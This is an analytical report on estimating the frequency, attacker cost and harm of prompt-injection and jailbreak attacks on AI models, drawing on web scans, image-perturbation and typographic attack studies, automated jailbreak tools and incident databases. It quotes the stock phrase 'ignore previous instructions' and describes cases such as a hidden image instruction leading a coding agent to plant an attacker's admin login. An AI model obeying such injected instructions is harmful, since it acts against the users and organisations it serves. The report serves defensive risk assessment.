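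The search produced 27,860 matches. Many pages contain the phrases searched for innocently, for instance in tutorials about prompt injection, so the researchers grouped similar matches and reviewed them, mostly by hand. They kept only text that works as an instruction to a machine, except that they accepted every match in an HTTP header (the technical information a server sends with a page), because such phrases have no ordinary reason to be there. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts.

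That is about 8 pages per million URLs. Counting every page with a match would have given 17 per million. An agent that reads a million pages a month would encounter about 8 with injections, if it chose pages the way Common Crawl does.

Khodayari and colleagues found lower injection rates on the 10,000 most popular domains and much higher rates beyond the top 100,000. Rates were higher for job listings, web hosting and shopping, even among some popular sites. A recruitment agent will therefore probably meet more injections than average, and an AI travel agent that reads airline sites will probably meet fewer. A team can adjust its estimate by finding a separate rate for each kind of site and weighting each rate by the share of the agent's traffic that goes there.

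The researchers also wanted to know what the injections were for, so they added 3,312 more from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, for a total of 15,387. They found the extra injections by searching for the phrases directly, so there is no page count to divide the larger total by to get a rate.

More than half of the combined set (8,469) are meant to make a model produce garbage, such as random numbers. Another 4,093 are meant to stop models from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and 3,096 to expose AI bots, for example by asking any AI that fills in a form to include a certain word. Injections with several purposes are counted under each. Only 13, on ten pages, are meant to steal data. Even if all ten pages came from Common Crawl, they would make up about 8 per billion URLs. Each row of the table therefore needs its own frequency. As far as these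 phrases can detect data theft, a team that enters the rate for all injections in that row overstates its frequency at least a thousandfold.

A scan also counts every injection present at the time, including old ones. When Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the same pages, 93% of the copies from three months earlier already contained an injection, as did 77% from six months earlier and 66% from a year earlier. The number present is the right figure for estimating how often an agent faces an attempt, because every visit to an old injection is a new attempt. But a team that scans every month and adds up the results will count most pages repeatedly. The older copies don't show how fast injections are spreading, because the researchers checked only pages that still had one in October and left out any whose owner had removed it.

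### How often models obeyed

Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether the injections work. They removed duplicate prompts, drew 100 of the rest at random, and asked 13 models to summarise pages that each contained one of them. Each model received every page in four forms: plain text, HTML (the page's source code), the server's raw response, and a structured snapshot of the displayed page. The researchers checked all 5,200 answers by hand.

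| | Share of runs in which the model obeyed |
|---|---|
| Small models, plain text | 8.0% |
| All models, plain text | 3.9% |
| All models, HTML | 1.1% |
| All models, snapshot | 1.1% |
| All models, raw response | 0.2% |

Plain text is the most dangerous form because it removes the markup that shows a model which instructions were hidden. The rates for HTML and raw responses are low partly because these inputs were too long for some models, and 20.3% of the HTML runs and 25.8% of the raw ones ended in an error. An error stops the attack from succeeding but doesn't show that the model would have resisted it.

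Multiplying eight pages per million by 3.9% gives a rough estimate of one obeyed injection per three million pages read as plain text. The estimate is rough because the 8 per million counts every copy of a prompt, while the 3.9% is a success rate per distinct prompt, since the researchers removed duplicates before the test. If the most copied prompts are the weakest, the estimate is too high. The test also covered only summaries, so it doesn't show whether an agent would go on to send the email or make the payment.

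### When one text makes a thousand finds

Most of the injections on the web follow a small number of templates. Khodayari and colleagues grouped prompts that shared most of their words and got 363 templates. Of these, 54 account for 95% of the 15,387 injections, and 144 appear only once. The table shows five of the most common.

| What the template asks the model to do | Injections | Pages | Hosts |
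|---|---|---|---|
| Return random numbers | 3,504 | 2,722 | 373 |
| Tell a story about a given topic | 1,463 | 1,463 | 2 |
| Send the user to another website | 1,262 | 359 | 1 |
| Repeat a fixed text indefinitely | 1,023 | 1,019 | 1,018 |
| Treat the page as the authoritative source | 541 | 540 | 1 |

The request for a story appears on 1,463 pages, but those pages belong to only two sites, so perhaps only two people decided to add it. The request to send users elsewhere appears three or four times on each page of a single site. Counting injections makes that request look more common than the fixed text, even though the fixed text is on a thousand times as many hosts.

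Counting hosts can also overstate the number of separate decisions to inject text. The figures for the fixed text almost match those for a header field called X-LLM, which Khodayari and colleagues found 1,022 times on 1,017 hosts. If these are the same injections, one piece of software or one administrator may have put the text on all of those servers.

Counting pages is the right way to estimate how many attempts an agent will meet this year, because the agent meets every copy. Counting distinct sources is better for estimating the uncertainty of that number. If the 9,676 pages in Common Crawl were independent finds, the total would have a margin of error of about 2% from chance alone. If each of the 285 hosts made a single decision covering all its pages, the margin would be at least 12%, and wider still because some hosts have far more pages than others. One site owner could remove over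 a thousand attempts at once by deleting a line from a page footer.

Copies of a template also tend to succeed or fail together against a given model, so a hundred copies are closer to one trial than to a hundred. The same concentration helps defenders, and Khodayari and colleagues suggest aiming defences at the common templates. This could quickly reduce the count, but an attacker who rewords the template may get past such a defence.

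Researchers disagree about whether the copying shows coordination. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* quotes researchers at Forcepoint, a security company, who take templates shared across domains as a sign of organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues see a practice becoming routine but say their data don't show coordination. A team can estimate this year's attempts without settling this, but next year's are harder to predict because organised attackers could switch to a new template all at once.

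### Rising finds and missing totals

Google published a similar scan in April 2026. Its researchers also used Common Crawl, whose monthly snapshots each contain 2 to 3 billion pages. They searched for known phrases, had the Gemini model judge whether each suspicious text was out of place on its page, and checked the results by hand. They found pranks, attempts to promote businesses in AI search results, messages meant to keep AI agents away, and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files. These attacks showed little sophistication, and the researchers saw no significant use of the advanced methods for stealing data that security experts had published in 2025.

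When Google repeated the scan on several snapshots, finds in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. If that growth continued every three months, the number would triple in a year. But Google gave no absolute counts. A rise from 25 finds to 33 could easily be chance, while a rise from 1,000 to 1,320 could not if the finds were independent. One person posting many copies of the same attack could also account for the whole increase. Snapshots vary in size, and a larger one would contain more malicious pages even if the proportion stayed the same. The increase is a reason to scan again soon, but a team can't enter it in the frequency column.

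Other security companies also report the attacks they find without saying how much material they examined. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes ten injections found by Forcepoint, with aims including fraud, data destruction and the theft of access keys.

*Fooling AI Agents* (2026), a report from Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, analyses injections that the security company's systems had detected. The most common aim was irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by data destruction (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5%). These percentages show which aims are common among the detected attacks, but not how often attacks occur.

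Frequency estimates depend heavily on where the researchers looked. In Unit 42's data, 37.8% of the injections were visible plain text. Khodayari and colleagues found that only 236 of 15,387 injections (1.5%) were visible. The two groups sampled different pages and defined visibility differently, so both figures could be right. A team would need to know which sample is closer to its own traffic before using either figure.

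### Why a text search finds no words in pictures

All these scans begin by searching text, so they miss instructions that appear only in images, just as the filter missed the line added to the invoice. A search for "ignore previous instructions" will find no photographs of those words, however many the web contains. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses multimodal injections and may therefore understate the risk to agents that work from screenshots.

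The count is also too high for those agents in one respect. About 87% of the injections are in places a person looking at the page wouldn't see, such as headers, comments and text with a font size near zero, and most of these won't appear in a screenshot. The 236 visible injections were on 222 pages, at most 0.2 per million URLs. Many others had vanished by the time the researchers loaded the pages in January 2026, or were on pages that failed to load. If all of those had been visible, the figure could be as high as 1.3 per million.

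That range leaves out some text that a model could read. Khodayari and colleagues classed text as hidden if its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1, a common accessibility standard, and 2,397 injections met this condition. A model may well be able to read pale grey text in a screenshot, although white text on a white background would be invisible. Instructions inside photographs, advertisements and scanned documents are also uncounted.

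People have tried such attacks outside laboratories. Unit 42 found a scam advertisement with 24 injection attempts on one page, all meant to make an AI reviewer approve it. One technique drew the instruction as pixels while the page loaded. But one page is not enough to estimate how often such attacks occur, and Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which one had worked against a deployed system that checks advertisements.

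Laboratory studies don't show how often each class of attack occurs. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) tested typographic attacks by rendering 1,000 harmful prompts as images and asking models to follow the instructions in them. Of the prompts, 58% were jailbreak texts and 23% came from GCG, a method that computes strings of characters to break a model's safeguards. These percentages reflect the collection the prompts came from, and attackers could use an entirely different mix.

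None of these sources measures how often attackers use images, sound or video against deployed models. A team can measure this for its own service by running text recognition on a random sample of uploaded pictures and searching the extracted text for suspicious instructions. This method covers typographic attacks, but perturbations and hidden sounds need their own detectors.

### Incident databases count harm, mostly by output

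Incident databases seem to avoid the detection problem, since a victim may report a loss without knowing how the attack worked. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is an early count of this kind, based on 191 cases reported in the media between January 2023 and March 2024. In nearly nine out of ten cases, people used a model's ordinary abilities, for instance to fake a politician's voice, rather than attacking the model. Most of the attacks on models were demonstrations by researchers. The only two real attacks were artists poisoning their own pictures to deter companies from training on them, and somebody releasing a chatbot without the usual safeguards.

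Marchal and colleagues also sorted the misuse by medium, with 86 entries for images, 78 for text, 51 for audio and 43 for video. These numbers describe what people produced with AI, not what they fed into a model, so they don't belong in a table of multimodal attacks. In one case, a finance worker transferred $25 million after a video call with AI-generated colleagues. The attackers used video to fool a person, so a filter on a model's video input would not have protected the worker.

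Later research has much more data but the same limitation. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) analysed 499 incidents from two public databases, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. It too recorded the type of output rather than input. If a picture of a doctored invoice made an assistant write a false payment instruction, the incident would count as text. To count incidents by input type, a team would have to reread the original reports and note how the attacker reached the model.

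Li, Bickersteth and colleagues found that malicious use was common, and that most incidents harmed people other than the system's user. They caution that their data probably don't reflect how often such harms occur, because the databases depend on what people report. An incident in both databases is also a single event, so a slow attack that adds a few poisoned pictures a month may never qualify.

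Frequency estimates also depend on the choice of categories. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) classified 133 incidents from the AI Incident Database and found mostly unreliable outputs and bias, whereas academic papers often focus too much on adversarial attacks. It also describes misuse as the most prevalent threat for generative AI, but its misuse category combines prompt injection and jailbreaks with deepfakes and disinformation, so a high total for the category is weak evidence that any one of them is common.

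The low numbers in incident databases are weak evidence that attacks on models are rare. An attack enters a database only if it causes harm or nearly does, somebody notices it, and somebody makes it public. Marchal and colleagues warn that the real number of compromises may be higher than the two they counted. The 12,075 injections of 2026 do not show a six-thousandfold increase over those two cases, because Marchal and colleagues counted news stories and the other group counted web pages that may never have made the news.

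Most recorded incidents are successful attacks, so multiplying their number by the attack's success rate underestimates expected loss. Suppose a database lists 10 successful payment diversions and the attack works 5% of the time. There were then about 200 attempts, or about 2,000 if only one success in ten becomes public. A team that treats the 10 as attempts and multiplies by 5% will expect half a diversion, when at least 10 occurred.

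### What zero finds can rule out

Several classes will have a count of zero. If the detector works at all, a zero count limits how high the frequency can plausibly be, but it doesn't mean the frequency is zero.

Suppose a fraction p of all images contains a certain attack, and a perfect detector checks n images chosen at random. The chance that a single image is clean is 1 − p, so the chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. If p were any higher, a sample with no finds would be a surprise. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np), which equals 0.05 when np is about 3. The bound is therefore

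p ≈ 3/n

With no finds in 100,000 images, the bound is 3 in 100,000, or 30 per million.

Real detectors miss some attacks. If the detector catches only a share s of them, each image has a chance of p × s of producing a find, and the same steps give

p ≈ 3/(n × s)

A detector that catches one attack in ten raises the bound for the same 100,000 images to 300 per million. A text search cannot detect words in photographs, so s is zero and the search puts no bound on how often attacks occur in images, even if it covers 1.2 billion pages.

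A team can estimate s, the share of attacks the detector finds, by mixing test attacks into the images and counting the detections. If the detector finds 10 out of 100, the best estimate is 10%, but the true share could plausibly be as low as 5%, which would double the bound to 600 per million. The test attacks should resemble what real attackers would send, because a detector that finds every perturbation made by one published method may find none made by another.

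The formula assumes that the images are independent, but uploads often are not. If 100,000 images came from 500 customers who each upload the same kind of form, the sample may provide little evidence about a new customer. A cautious team would set n to 500 and estimate the share of customers who might send an attack, which could be as high as 0.6% even with a perfect detector.

The true frequency could also be anywhere below the bound, including zero. A team that enters 300 per million as its best guess will give too much priority to the classes it has examined least. It should record the figure as an upper bound, along with the number of images checked and the value of s.

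### From finds to attempts per year

The table below gives estimates of how often each class of attack occurs in a hypothetical service's first year. Users upload 3 million images, and an agent reads another million on the web and in documents. The team has checked only part of this traffic.

| Class | Confirmed finds | Items checked | Share caught | Frequency | Attempts per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
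| Harmful requests shown as images of text | 720 | 2,000,000 uploads | 60% | 600 per million | 1,800 |
| Instructions in images that an agent reads | 12 | 500,000 images | 40% | 60 per million | 60 |
| Adversarial perturbations in uploads | 0 | 100,000 uploads | 10% | Below 300 per million | Below 900 |
| Audio attacks | None | None | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The last column matters because the rates are measured against different kinds of traffic. The team can compare 60 attacks per million images that an agent reads with 600 per million uploads by multiplying each rate by its yearly traffic.

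Suppose that 9 of the 12 planted instructions are the same sentence in one supplier's documents. The estimate of 60 attempts a year still holds if the supplier keeps sending such documents. If the team blocks that supplier, only 3 of the instructions remain and the estimate falls to 15. The 12 instructions come from at most four sources, too few to support a precise figure, so the team might note that the 60 could easily be 20 or 150.

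The team has found no perturbations, but it can't yet rank them below planted instructions, because the upper bound of 900 perturbation attempts is 15 times the 60 attempts for planted instructions. Checking another 100,000 images with the same detector and again finding nothing would halve the bound to 150 per million. Rechecking the original 100,000 images with a detector that catches half of all perturbations would lower it to 60 per million, if that detector also found nothing. The team has no bound for audio until it checks some recordings, and it may struggle to get money for that check without any measured attempts.

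## Estimating attacker effort and automation

A team that has no counts for a class of attacks, such as the audio attacks in the table above, can still estimate how much work those attacks take. Somebody will probably try an attack that any customer can copy from a web page, but few people can try one that requires a private copy of the model. These estimates also help a team predict when its existing counts will change.

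### Five components of effort

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that defenders should judge threats partly by how much money and labour they require from the attacker. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks against machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human labour. Papers on attacks usually reported the number of queries instead.

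The number of queries is a poor measure of what an attack costs. In a 2021 contest, teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with the fewest queries. The winners needed 320 queries but were the last to submit, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. If a query costs one cent, the winners spent $2.88 less than the third-placed team. That would pay for about a minute of work by the human experts in Zhang and colleagues' tests, who cost nearly $140 an hour.

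The scale below rates five components of effort separately. Each level has a criterion that two people can check without having to agree on how difficult an attack feels.

| | 1 (little effort) | 2 | 3 (much effort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | A free account, a public web page or a downloadable model is enough | The attacker needs a business account, or must find out which model the service runs | The attacker needs private model weights or a way to change the training data |
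| Skill | A person can copy a published example unchanged | A person has to adapt published code | Nobody has published working code |
| Computing | A laptop or phone | One rented GPU (the kind of processor that runs AI models) for less than a day | Anything more |
| Queries per success | Up to 10 | 11 to 1,000 | More than 1,000 |
| Reuse | The same file works again unchanged | Software makes a new version for each use | A person makes a new version for each use |

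A harmful request drawn as a picture scores 1 each for access, skill and computing. Derner and Batistič measured an average success rate of 16.4% on GPT-4.1 mini, or about six attempts per success, so the attack also scores 1 for attempts. It scores 2 for reuse because each request needs its own picture, though a short script can draw it.

Adding the five scores can mislead. An attack that needs private weights but is otherwise trivial scores 3 for access and 1 for everything else, for a total of 7. A perturbation computed on a downloadable model might score 1 for access and 2 for everything else, for a total of 9. The first attack looks easier by total, but almost nobody outside the company can launch it, while anyone with a rented GPU can launch the second. A team should keep the five scores separate and check whether an attacker could avoid the requirement behind each 3.

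### Why a survey of papers can't fill in the access row

About a quarter of the works in Jain and colleagues' survey (16 of 65) assume that the attacker knows the model's internals (white-box access), while 36 assume black-box access. These figures count researchers' assumptions, so the share of real attackers with white-box access may be different.

The counts describe what researchers assumed. Jain and colleagues included only peer-reviewed work, so an attack had to interest reviewers to be counted. Each paper also counts once, however many people, if any, later used its method. Researchers often choose white-box access because it lets them find out how badly a model can fail, which is a good reason to run an experiment even if no criminal would work that way.

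White-box access also isn't always hard to get. If a firm runs an open-weight model, an attacker only needs to learn which one. The team therefore can't score the access row from the label in a paper, and has to look at its own product and write down what an outsider could obtain.

### The cost of one success

When a team can put rough prices on the components, it can combine them into a single figure:

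Cost per success = (building cost ÷ number of uses + cost per attempt) ÷ success rate

Building cost includes the attacker's labour and computing before the first attempt. Dividing it by the number of attempts gives the building cost per attempt, and dividing that by the success rate gives the building cost per successful attempt. The figures in this table are illustrative.

| | Perturbation, reused | Perturbation, rebuilt for every use | Typographic image |
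|---|---|---|---|
| Building cost | $2,000 | $2,000 | $10 |
| Uses per build | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Cost per attempt | $0.01 | $0.01 | $0.01 |
| Success rate | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| Cost per success | $201 | About $200,000 | $0.40 |

Spreading $2,000 over 1,000 uses of the reused perturbation gives $2 per use. Adding one cent to send it brings this to $2.01, and dividing by 0.01 gives $201. The typographic image costs one cent to build and one cent to send per use, and dividing that $0.02 by 0.05 gives $0.40.

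The perturbation costs about 500 times as much per success, mostly because of the cost of building it. A fivefold difference in success rate explains only a small part of the gap. The building cost per success falls as the attacker reuses the file. After a million uses, the perturbation would cost $1.20 per success and the typographic image $0.20. A defender who can stop a file from working twice, for instance by recognising exact copies, removes most of the saving from reuse, unless software can produce new versions cheaply.

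The formula can also show which attacks a countermeasure will discourage. If the service bans accounts after 100 suspicious attempts and a new account costs $5, each attempt costs the attacker five cents more. The cost per success rises from $0.40 to $1.40 for the typographic image and from $201 to $206 for the perturbation. Such bans make cheap, repetitive attacks several times more expensive but hardly affect an attacker who has already spent $2,000.

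### Whether real attackers choose the cheap method

If attackers do choose the attacks that take the least effort, a typographic image should appear in the logs long before a perturbation. Apruzzese and colleagues made the general case for this before multimodal chatbots were common. They searched the AI Incident Database for real incidents that involved adversarial examples or gradients and found none. Gradients are the results of the white-box calculation described above, which shows an attacker how to change each pixel.

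The researchers also obtained data from a security company's phishing detector. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to review. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the others, they found evasion tricks that had been known for decades.

That evidence is good, but it covers only the 9,000 pages the detector was unsure about. If an attacker had used gradients well enough to make the detector confidently wrong, the page would have passed without review and never entered the sample. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they cannot yet prove that real attackers don't compute gradients.

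Bullwinkel, Kumar and colleagues (2025) drew eight lessons from red-teaming (attacking to find weaknesses) more than 100 of Microsoft's generative AI products, including that attackers don't need to compute gradients to break an AI system. Simple methods often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and in one case the testers got past a vision-language model's safeguards by laying text over an image. This gives criminals a reason to use simple attacks, but it isn't evidence that they do, because the testers chose their own methods.

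Some later support for the claim only repeats earlier work. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient attacks are impractical against software that detects network intrusions, but it relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for the absence of real cases. It also argues that outsiders have neither the model's gradients nor a way to query the model. The point about queries doesn't apply to a public chatbot, which anyone can query repeatedly.

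Reports of real gradient attacks also need checking. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed published "real-world" cases, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public collection of attacks on AI systems. It notes that academics carried out some of these attacks without malice, occasionally against production systems. Those cases show that an attack is possible, but not who would want to carry it out.

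The best newer evidence for this is the web scan described above. Khodayari and colleagues found thousands of copied sentences, but a text search can't show how many people tried something more elaborate.

Attacks can now require little computing. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) used only the vision encoder to calculate how to alter pictures, leaving out the much larger language model behind it. The encoder held between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters in the four open models they tested. On Qwen2.5-VL, altering one picture this way took about 100 seconds on a single high-end GPU. Using the whole model for the calculation took more than 20 minutes and still failed.

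At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, 100 seconds costs about eight cents. Zini and colleagues' smallest changes made Qwen2.5-VL describe a different, randomly chosen picture 9.2% of the time. With another cent added per attempt, each success costs about $1, even though the attacker recalculates the change for every picture. This estimate excludes the labour of setting up the software, but it is far below $200,000.

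In the same test, success rates ranged from 2.0% on Phi-3.5-Vision to 41% on Granite-Vision. If the attacker only wanted the description to be wrong, the rate was at least 93% on every model. A wrong description may be enough for someone who wants to hide a picture's contents from an automatic moderator, so a perturbation could be the low-effort method for that goal.

Attackers can also do without exact gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes how an attacker could try random changes and keep whichever works best. This method needs only enough queries, so the fact that attackers don't compute gradients in practice doesn't justify ranking perturbations low.

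The safest claim is that attackers prefer methods that are cheap relative to the alternatives at the time. If a team installs a filter that reads text in images, the typographic attack's success rate may fall from 5% to 0.05%, which raises its cost per success from $0.40 to $40. Attackers who still want the result will look at the next cheapest method, so the team should then recalculate the costs of the other methods instead of assuming that attackers will give up.

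### How far perturbations transfer

Zini and colleagues had a copy of each model they attacked and left transfer to other models for future work. In an early test of transfer, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tried image jailbreaks on more than 40 open models. Images computed for one model or a group of models almost never worked on others, except very closely related versions. Chen and colleagues later measured 0% transfer for two methods of planting a command, as described above.

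*VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) explains why other papers report success rates of 60 to 80% for similar attacks. Many of those tests count any change in the model's answer as a success, while *VisInject* separates disturbing the answer from planting content the attacker chose.

The researchers picked seven target phrases, including a web address, a request for a card number and an order to ignore previous instructions. For each phrase, they computed an image using two, three or four open models at once, which took 7 to 19 minutes on one GPU. A ready-made neural network then turned that image into faint noise, which they laid over seven ordinary pictures. They asked the models harmless questions about each picture, with and without the noise, and compared 6,615 pairs of answers. The last column below is based on an assumed total cost of one cent per attempt.

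| What counts as success | Pairs | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wording of the answer changes markedly | About 4,390 | 66.4% | $0.015 |
| Any trace of the target appears | 50 | 0.756% | $1.32 |
| The phrase or a close variant appears | 19 | 0.287% | $3.48 |
| The exact phrase appears | 2 | 0.030% | $33 |

The same attack can appear to take two thousand times less effort under one definition of success than under another. The broadest definition also favours the attacker because it counts answers that differ only in wording. When another language model judged the answers by meaning, it found a substantial change in 46.6% of the pairs.

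Even the 66.4% combines three models that were disturbed almost every time with BLIP-2, which never was, although Liu and Lao had used BLIP-2 in computing every image. They suggest several causes, including that BLIP-2 shrinks the picture and compresses it into 32 vectors, but they didn't run an experiment to tell these causes apart. They also report that the disturbance rate rose from 50.0% to 66.2% and then 74.7% as they added models to the calculation. Nearly all of that rise came from BLIP-2's share of the answers falling from a half to a third and then a quarter.

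The planted phrases appeared where they fitted the picture. Both exact successes put the web address into answers about a screenshot of computer code. Of the seven pictures, a scanned bill most often led to answers containing any target content, at a rate of 1.4%. In one case the model described the bill as a payment receipt and invented account details. This case deserves the invoice team's attention, although inventing an account field is far from changing a supplier's bank details. No answer showed any trace of the order to ignore previous instructions.

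These low rates don't measure transfer to unknown models, because Liu and Lao tested each image only on models they had used to compute it. They tested transfer once, by uploading their best image to GPT-4o by hand. The model detected distortion in the image, read the code correctly and didn't mention the web address. By the method used above for zero finds, one failure in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as high as 95%. GPT-4o is also an old model by now.

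Liu and Lao say their noise-generating network produces perturbations that transfer to closed commercial models. This need not conflict with the results of Chen and colleagues, who tried to plant an exact command rather than just push a description in a general direction. For now, a team using a closed model could reasonably assume a very low success rate for perturbations that plant commands and a higher one for perturbations that only cause mistakes.

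### Attacks that software writes and improves

Reusing a file automates only the last step. A more capable attacker program also writes the attack, reads the model's answer and tries again. To score automation, the team can ask what a person would have to do for the hundredth attempt. Automation is low if the person writes that attempt, medium if a script sends out a template the person wrote, and high if software writes and revises each attempt by itself.

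In *IDEATOR* (2025), one vision-language model wrote the text of a jailbreak and a description of a picture to go with it, an image generator drew the picture, and the attacking model revised both after seeing the target's reply. The attack succeeded on 94% of requests against MiniGPT-4, an early open model, with an average of 5.34 queries. *ARMs* (2025), which also used images, is an agent that chooses among many ready-made attack strategies for multimodal models, combines them and adapts to the replies. Neither system needs access to the target's internals, so both could be used against a closed service.

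*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) used only text. The study began with two Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and later added Fable 5.1. An open-weight model without safeguards attacked them with 7,826 harmful requests, using up to four families of methods. The study counted an answer as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, found it harmful.

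| Confirmed successes per attempt | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search that branches and revises after each reply | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| One persuasive rewording, no feedback | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises, such as ciphers and role-play | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |

The fixed disguises take the least effort to reuse but are now nearly useless against these models, so attackers can't simply pick the method that takes the least effort per attempt. On Fable 5.1, the persuasive rewording uses one query per attempt and works about once in 13 attempts, while the search can use many queries per attempt and works about once in 11. The rewording therefore probably needs far fewer queries per success on that model. On Fable 5, the rewording works about once in 237 attempts.

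Later search steps also brought diminishing returns. Against Fable 5, 247 of 477 recorded first successes came at the first of three steps. An attacker who wants many successes may do better to stop early and move on to another request. Franco also abandoned one campaign against Fable 5.1 because of its cost. That campaign used a fourth method, which repeatedly rewrites a request.

The comparison between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 doesn't isolate the change in the model, because Franco attacked the newer model with a newer attacker, which may have been more effective. The tests also left out the filters and monitoring that surround a finished product. No attack used an image, so the percentages don't belong in any image row of the team's table. The procedure does carry over to images, because a program that can revise a sentence after a refusal can also revise the words in a picture or have another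 model draw a new one. HackAgent, the software Franco used, is open source, so an attacker could adapt it without building the loop from scratch.

### Why past counts can mislead

A gradual fall in the cost of an attack can cause a sudden rise in attempts, because an attacker who wants money has no reason to start until a success costs less than it brings in. Suppose a success is worth $5 to the attacker and an attempt costs five cents. At Fable 5's success rate for persuasive rewording, a success costs about $12, so the attack loses money. At Fable 5.1's rate, a success costs about $0.66, so the attack makes money. The defender could not have predicted the resulting rise in attempts from earlier logs, even if they covered years. The $5 and five-cent figures are invented, and part of the difference in rates may come from the newer attacking model, but the effect on the defender would be the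 same either way.

Automation also removes the limit that working hours place on attackers. If three attackers each prepare 20 doctored images a year by hand, a service receives 60. If they each use software to prepare 2,000, it receives 6,000, even though the number of attackers and the kind of attack have not changed. When a team finds no attacks in a year, the upper bound it calculates on their frequency applies only to that year's conditions, and a larger sample from the same year would not remove this limitation.

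The logs may not show the increase in attempts, because software can reword every attack and a detector that recognised the old copied templates will miss more of them. Suppose attempts rise from 60 to 600 a year while the share the detector catches falls from 40% to 4%. The team finds 24 attacks in both years and concludes that nothing has changed. To notice the increase, it would have to retest the detector on newly generated attacks rather than the ones it used for its original estimate.

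A team can record the date and the model version next to each effort estimate. It should recalculate when the supplier changes the model, when someone publishes a tool that automates the attack, or when a new defence blocks an easier route. For the coming year, it can enter two frequencies, one from its corrected counts and one that assumes the attack has been automated. For the doctored images, those would be 60 and 6,000. Because that range is so wide, the team needs a good estimate of how much harm each successful attack would do it.

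## Estimating the harm of a successful attack

As with the doctored invoice, the harm a planted line does depends on what the model is allowed to do. It also depends on who checks its work, so a team has to estimate severity for its own product. Public scoring scales can help, but scores on two recent ones for AI also depend on how easy an attack is, which the invoice team already counts when it estimates frequency.

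### One picture in three systems

Suppose a model reads a picture that contains a planted line and obeys the line instead of the user. The severity of that success is the average loss that follows:

Severity = sum of (chance of each outcome after a success × cost of that outcome)

If the model writes product captions for an online shop, the usual outcome is a wrong description and perhaps a refund.

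A successful attack on a model that reads medical images can lead to a missed cancer. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (*Nature Communications*, 2025), Clusmann and colleagues hid instructions in medical images and ran 594 attacks on Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Reka Core. The attacks needed no access to the models' parameters, and people would not easily notice the hidden text. All four models could be led to give harmful answers, such as leaving out a visible lesion. These models are old by now, and the study measured their answers, not what happened to patients. To estimate patient harm, a hospital has to know who reads the model's answer and what they do with it.

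An agent that changes code or pays bills can do damage before anyone reads its answer. IT-Online reports a test by DeepKeep, a security vendor, in which a developer asked a model to add a simple information page to a website. An image in the project's files contained hidden instructions, and the model also added a login system with an administrator account for the attacker. DeepKeep says four models from OpenAI and Anthropic were susceptible, with varying success rates. This is a vendor's claim about its own discovery, but it illustrates the kind of harm an agent can do. The extra login does no harm until the attacker uses it, and the harm then depends on what the site stores, ranging from a defaced page on a site that only lists opening hours to the copying of every customer record on a site that keeps them.

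The table lists invented costs for one successful attack on each kind of system. The figures in the last column apply if a person checks the model's work and catches 90% of the bad results in time.

| System | What happens if the model obeys | Loss if nobody checks | Loss with a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption writer | A wrong description goes online | $50 | $5 |
| Medical image reader | A tumour goes unreported and treatment starts late | $400,000 | $40,000 |
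| Agent that pays bills | One payment goes to the attacker | $40,000 | $4,000 |

The largest loss is 80,000 times the smallest, even though the picture and the model could be the same in every row. A team that spends a month refining its estimate of an attack's success rate and then guesses the severity would probably have done better to spend that month estimating severity.

A human check that catches 90% of attacks can be counted in either the severity or the success rate. It lowers the severity if "success" means that the model followed the attacker's instructions, but lowers the success rate if "success" means that money left the account. Counting it in both would make the expected loss ten times too low. The 90% also needs testing, because a radiologist who studies the scan before seeing the model's report may catch more than one who reads the report first.

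Some of the harm seen in an attack would have happened without it. Suppose a model misses 20 of every 100 tumours in clean scans and 60 of every 100 in scans with planted text. The attack then causes 40 of the 60 misses, and a hospital that attributes all 60 to it overstates the harm by half.

A hospital may also refuse to put a price on a late diagnosis. It can count harmed patients separately, but then someone has to decide how to weigh harm to patients against financial loss when the two measures rank attacks differently.

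### How people disagreed about one jailbreak

People can disagree about severity even when they largely agree on what the model did. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the most prominent example so far, a text jailbreak from June 2026. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, a restricted version of its Mythos model, which is highly capable at cyberattacks. Within days, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had bypassed its safeguards.

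The Commerce Department then barred all foreign nationals from using the model. It was the first time the US government had used export controls to restrict an AI model. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), the order came on 12 June. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut Fable 5 down for everyone.

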